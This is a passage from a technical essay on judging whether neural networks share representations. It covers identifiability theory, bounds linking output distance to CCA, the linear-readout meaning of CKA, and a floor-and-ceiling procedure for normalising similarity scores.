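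A stricter standard is the similarity between two runs of one training recipe. If two models with different objectives reach it, then changing the objective altered the representation no more than changing the random seed did, as far as the score can detect. This is the most direct way to judge the effect of an objective, but two runs of one recipe may differ a lot. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in its last layer. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The mean CCA correlation between the two runs was 0.55, so a model with a different objective could meet this standard while arranging the classes in yet another order. Two neurons are an extreme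 case because they leave few ways to place ten classes near one another, and wider layers may be more consistent.

Two representations can also reach the ceiling despite differences that the score doesn't detect. For example, a BERT layer still reached the CKA ceiling after most of its principal components were removed.

### Equal up to a stated kind of map

We can also decide which differences between representations don't matter and require a match in everything else. Kornblith and colleagues argued for ignoring only rotation and uniform scaling. Identifiability theory, which studies how much a model's outputs determine what is inside it, gives a reason to ignore any difference that amounts to an invertible linear map.

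Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that turn their last layer into probabilities with the formula

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)).

Here f(x) is the last layer's vector of M numbers for input x, and g(y) is the model's vector of the same length for each possible output y. The sum runs over all possible outputs. Next-token predictors, masked-token predictors and ordinary classifiers have this form. So does contrastive predictive coding, which trains a model to pick the true patch of an image from a set of distractors.

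Suppose that a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input and output. The proof that the two last layers match up to an invertible linear map is short:

1. Take two outputs a and b, and divide P(a | x) by P(b | x). The sum in the denominator cancels.
2. Take the logarithm, which leaves f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)). The two models give the same probabilities, so this number equals f′(x) · (g′(a) − g′(b)).
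3. Do this for M pairs of outputs. Put the M difference vectors into the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The matrix in front of f′(x) is the same for every input.

Suppose two models each have one neuron and assign the same probabilities to the outputs "cat" and "dog" for every photograph. If the log ratio of the two probabilities is 2 for some photograph, a model with g(cat) − g(dog) = 1 must have an activation of 2, and a model with a difference of 4 must have an activation of 0.5. The second model's activation is a quarter of the first's for every photograph.

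Step 4 needs M linearly independent difference vectors, which requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models usually meet this condition, but many image classifiers don't. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1,600 neurons in its last layer and about 50,000 possible tokens, while a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons before its output and only 1,000 ImageNet labels. Kornblith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers had 64 neurons and ten classes, so their outputs could determine at most nine directions of the last layer. This fits the finding that two such networks agreed along only about ten directions.

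Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee a high CKA, because an invertible linear map can stretch one feature and shrink another. Two models that differ only in this way can have identical outputs and still have a CKA of 0.20, the value in the example with duplicated neurons. Stretching a direction can also change which inputs are nearest neighbours. The theorem therefore doesn't support the stronger Platonic claim that models converge on the same distances.

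Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction on four sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and computed SVCCA at the last layer and at three earlier ones. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier layers, as expected from a theorem that covers only the last layer. But the theorem requires the last layers to have the same width, and these four have different widths, so the result is a natural extension of the theory, not a strict test of it. In a separate experiment with contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, linear similarity between runs rose with the amount of training data and the number of hidden neurons.

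### When the outputs are nearly the same

Two separately trained models almost never give identical probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly equal representations. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) show that whether this is true depends on how we measure "nearly equal".

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models with a KL divergence as small as we like and unrelated last layers:

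1. Give each output a vector of length ρ pointing in its own direction, and place each input's vector closest to the direction of its correct output.
2. For the second model, shuffle which output has which direction, and move each group of inputs along with its output.
3. Increase ρ. Both models become nearly certain of the correct output, so their probabilities become nearly the same. The groups of inputs stay in a different order, and with a suitable shuffle no linear map can undo the difference.

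As ρ increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA correlation never rose above 0.001.

This happens because of improbable outputs. If one model gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds about 0.000007 to the KL divergence. But the proof of the theorem uses the logarithms of these probabilities, which differ by 6.9. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have very different last layers. The CIFAR-10 runs with the misplaced trucks show the same reordering of classes, but their outputs weren't nearly equal, since their KL divergence was about 1.1.

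Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between output distributions, based on how much the differences in log probability vary across inputs and outputs. If this distance is at most ε, a dissimilarity score for the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of neurons in the last layer. The score can't exceed 1, so with two neurons the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25, and for the two CIFAR-10 runs ε was about 1.55. With 768 neurons, ε would have to be below 0.00065. Still, in experiments on a synthetic classification task, wider networks had closer output distributions and more similar representations.

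A later paper from the same group gives a more practical bound. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits, which are the dot products f(x) · g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities. They centre each input's logits so that they add up to zero. The squared logit distance d² is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' logits, averaged over inputs. Their result is

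mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along the M directions that its last layer can produce. To take made-up values, with M = 50, μ = 1 and d² = 10, the mean CCA is at least 0.8. If μ is only 0.01, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Small but real directions of variation are therefore the hardest to guarantee.

A small KL divergence also limits the logit distance d, but only if neither model gives any output a probability below some minimum τ. In that case d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't be larger than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least about 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees at best that d² is below about 23,000. Real language models give many tokens far smaller probabilities, which makes the bound even weaker.

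The researchers tested the difference by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. Some students learned to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising the KL divergence, while others learned to match its logits.

| What the student matched | Mean CCA with teacher, synthetic data | Mean CCA with teacher, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.58 | 0.52 | 48.0% |
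| Logits (squared differences) | 0.999 | 0.76 | 49.3% |
| Logits (absolute differences) | 0.999 | 0.77 | 49.2% |

On the synthetic data, all the students classified 99.9% of inputs correctly, so accuracy could not show whether the representations matched. On generated bird images, the teacher's last layer also encoded attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could barely recover these attributes from students trained to match the teacher's probabilities, but did much better with students trained to match its logits.

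On the synthetic data and the bird images, students that matched logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than students trained to minimise that divergence. Some of the difference in representation may therefore come from less successful training rather than from the KL divergence being the wrong measure.

### Why models with different objectives fall outside the theorems

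All these results compare two models that assign probabilities to the same outputs given the same inputs. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels and a next-token predictor chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so their probabilities can't be equal or nearly equal. Both belong to the family that Roeder and colleagues studied, but the theorem relates only members that share an output distribution. A masked autoencoder that restores pixels is outside the family, because it doesn't give probabilities over a set of outputs.

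Masked and next-token models come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions, because they can share a vocabulary. If we hide only the last word of a text, a masked model predicts it from the same words as a next-token model. If both gave exactly the true probabilities and their last layers had the same width, the theorem would imply that their vectors for that position are linearly related. When the hidden word is in the middle of a text, the masked model also uses the words that follow, so the theorem doesn't apply.

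The theorem also covers only the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem, and in the biomedical models the objective had its clearest effect in the lowest eight layers. Identifiability is therefore a good reason to expect two next-token predictors trained well on the same text to have similar last layers, but it gives almost no reason to expect this of a next-token predictor and an image classifier.

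### The same information for a linear readout

Models trained on different objectives could still contain the same information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. This definition ignores geometry, which makes it too easy to satisfy on a finite test set. If two networks each give every test input a unique vector, either network's vector is enough to identify the input, so even an untrained network contains the same information as a trained one.

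Restricting the question to what a linear readout can recover makes it more useful, because a later layer can easily use such information. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that some familiar scores already measure agreement between readouts:

1. Give each input a target number, and find each model's best weighted sum of neurons for predicting the targets, with a penalty for large weights.
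2. Multiply the two models' predictions input by input and add up the products.
3. Average the result over random targets, in which one input's number is uncorrelated with any other's.
4. Divide by the square root of the product of the same averages for each model paired with itself.

The result is exactly linear CKA if the penalty applies to the size of the readout weights, and the average squared CCA correlation if it applies to the size of the predictions. Reading a direction along which activations vary little requires large weights, so under a penalty on weights such directions contribute little to CKA.

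An average over random targets can hide complete disagreement on particular ones. The two models that shared only their one large direction had a CKA of 0.91, but if the target follows one of the first model's ten small directions, the best readout from the second model predicts zero for every input. The paper suggests that one could also report agreement on the worst target, which here is 0. Ordinary tasks also differ from random targets, since they usually give similar inputs similar targets.

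The paper also shows that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, the average distance between their readouts must be small. A small readout distance implies a small Procrustes distance only when the difference between the two similarity matrices is concentrated in a few directions. In many dimensions, a small readout distance may mean little. For example, if two unrelated representations each spread their variance evenly over 100 directions, and each similarity matrix is scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, the average squared distance between their readouts is 0.02, because the average squared size of each readout is only 0.01.

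A better test of this standard is to choose the properties in advance, train a linear probe for each on both models, and compare accuracy on new inputs. Equal accuracy is evidence that a linear readout can recover those properties from both models. It isn't evidence about untested properties, and two models can pass while arranging the inputs quite differently.

Representational similarity alone doesn't settle whether two models will make similar predictions, although that sounds like the most demanding standard for sharing a representation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found a higher average CKA where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). This is weak evidence that disagreement goes with similarity, because the scores are raw, come from at most 800 inputs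 and layers with more than 1,000 neurons, and were higher between untrained networks (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). A raw CKA above 0.9 in this setting doesn't show that two models will answer alike.

### Reporting a score between a floor and a ceiling

In Gröger and colleagues' calibrated score, 1 is a perfect match. Two runs of one recipe rarely reach it, so it is an unfair target for two different objectives. A more complete procedure would also measure the ceiling:

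1. Choose the inputs, and state how many there are and where they come from.
2. Fix a rule for choosing layers. If the rule searches for the best pair, apply the same search when estimating the floor and the ceiling.
3. State which maps the score should ignore, such as rotations or all invertible linear maps.
4. State the grain of the comparison. For mutual k-NN, this means k and its share of the gallery.
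5. Estimate the floor by shuffling, and the ceiling from models expected to agree, on the same inputs.
6. Declare the margin, which is how close to the ceiling a score must come to count as sharing a representation.
7. Compute the score and report (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor), along with the three numbers that went into it.
8. Repeat the comparison with a score that fails in different ways.

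Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results. Huh and colleagues chose mutual k-NN after CKA had shown a weak trend, and a margin chosen after seeing the results would raise the same doubt about whether the choice was made to fit them. A margin also keeps researchers from making the common mistake of treating a difference that isn't statistically significant as no difference. With only two seeds, nearly any gap between objectives can fail to reach significance. To claim that two models share a representation, researchers should show that the whole confidence interval for the normalised score lies above the margin.

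For the last step, linear CKA and RSA are a poor combination because a few dominant directions can raise both scores. Mutual k-NN complements CKA better, and a linear map tested on new inputs can detect agreement in the low-variance directions that barely affect CKA.

### Working through an overlap of 0.16

Huh and colleagues' highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, with ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. The floor is 10/1,023, or 0.0098. If the ceiling is 1, the normalised score is

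(0.16 − 0.0098)/(1 − 0.0098) = 0.15.

Koepke and colleagues use nearly the same correction for chance and point out that it hardly changes the scores. If every input had the same overlap, intersection over union would give about 0.09 for the same lists. A reader who compared the two numbers could mistake a difference between formulas for a difference between models.

The ceiling matters far more. Pairs of vision models shared 48% to 68% of their ten nearest neighbours. The lower two ceilings in this table are made up to show what it would take to change the conclusion.

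| Ceiling | Where it comes from | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical representations | 0.15 |
| 0.68 | Vision models that agree most | 0.22 |
| 0.48 | Vision models that agree least | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | Illustrative | 0.52 |
| 0.20 | Illustrative | 0.79 |

Suppose we had declared a margin of 0.8, again only as an illustration. An overlap of 0.16 would fall short under every ceiling in the table, though only narrowly under the last. With a ceiling of 0.48, the models would need an overlap of about 0.39, or nearly four shared neighbours in ten. Someone who thinks 0.16 is strong alignment has to argue that the right ceiling is below 0.20.

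The ceiling should arguably be below 0.48, because two vision models receive the same pixels, while a language model and a vision model receive different inputs. If one language model were given two independently written captions for each photograph and its two sets of representations overlapped by only 0.30, the overlap of 0.15 between language and vision models would be about halfway from chance to the ceiling. That would be much better than 0.15 looks on its own, but still far from sharing a representation.

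How fine the comparison is can change the result even more than the ceiling does. Take the agreement between two sizes of DINOv2 as the ceiling. The normalised single-nearest-neighbour score of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA is then 0.13 to 0.16 when the neighbour is chosen from 1,024 inputs, and at most 0.003 when it is chosen from 15 million. Claims about sharing broad categories and claims about sharing fine distinctions need separate margins, and a result for one can't replace a result for the other.

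The floor matters most when the ceiling is low, as it is for the biomedical language models. Their CKA was 0.44 between objectives and 0.50 between seeds, and nobody has measured the floor. If the floor were 0.10, the normalised score would be 0.34/0.40, or 0.85. If it were 0.30, the score would be 0.14/0.20, or 0.70, which is below the margin of 0.8. When the floor and ceiling are this close, a small error in either changes the score a lot, so a single pair of seeds isn't enough to estimate the ceiling.
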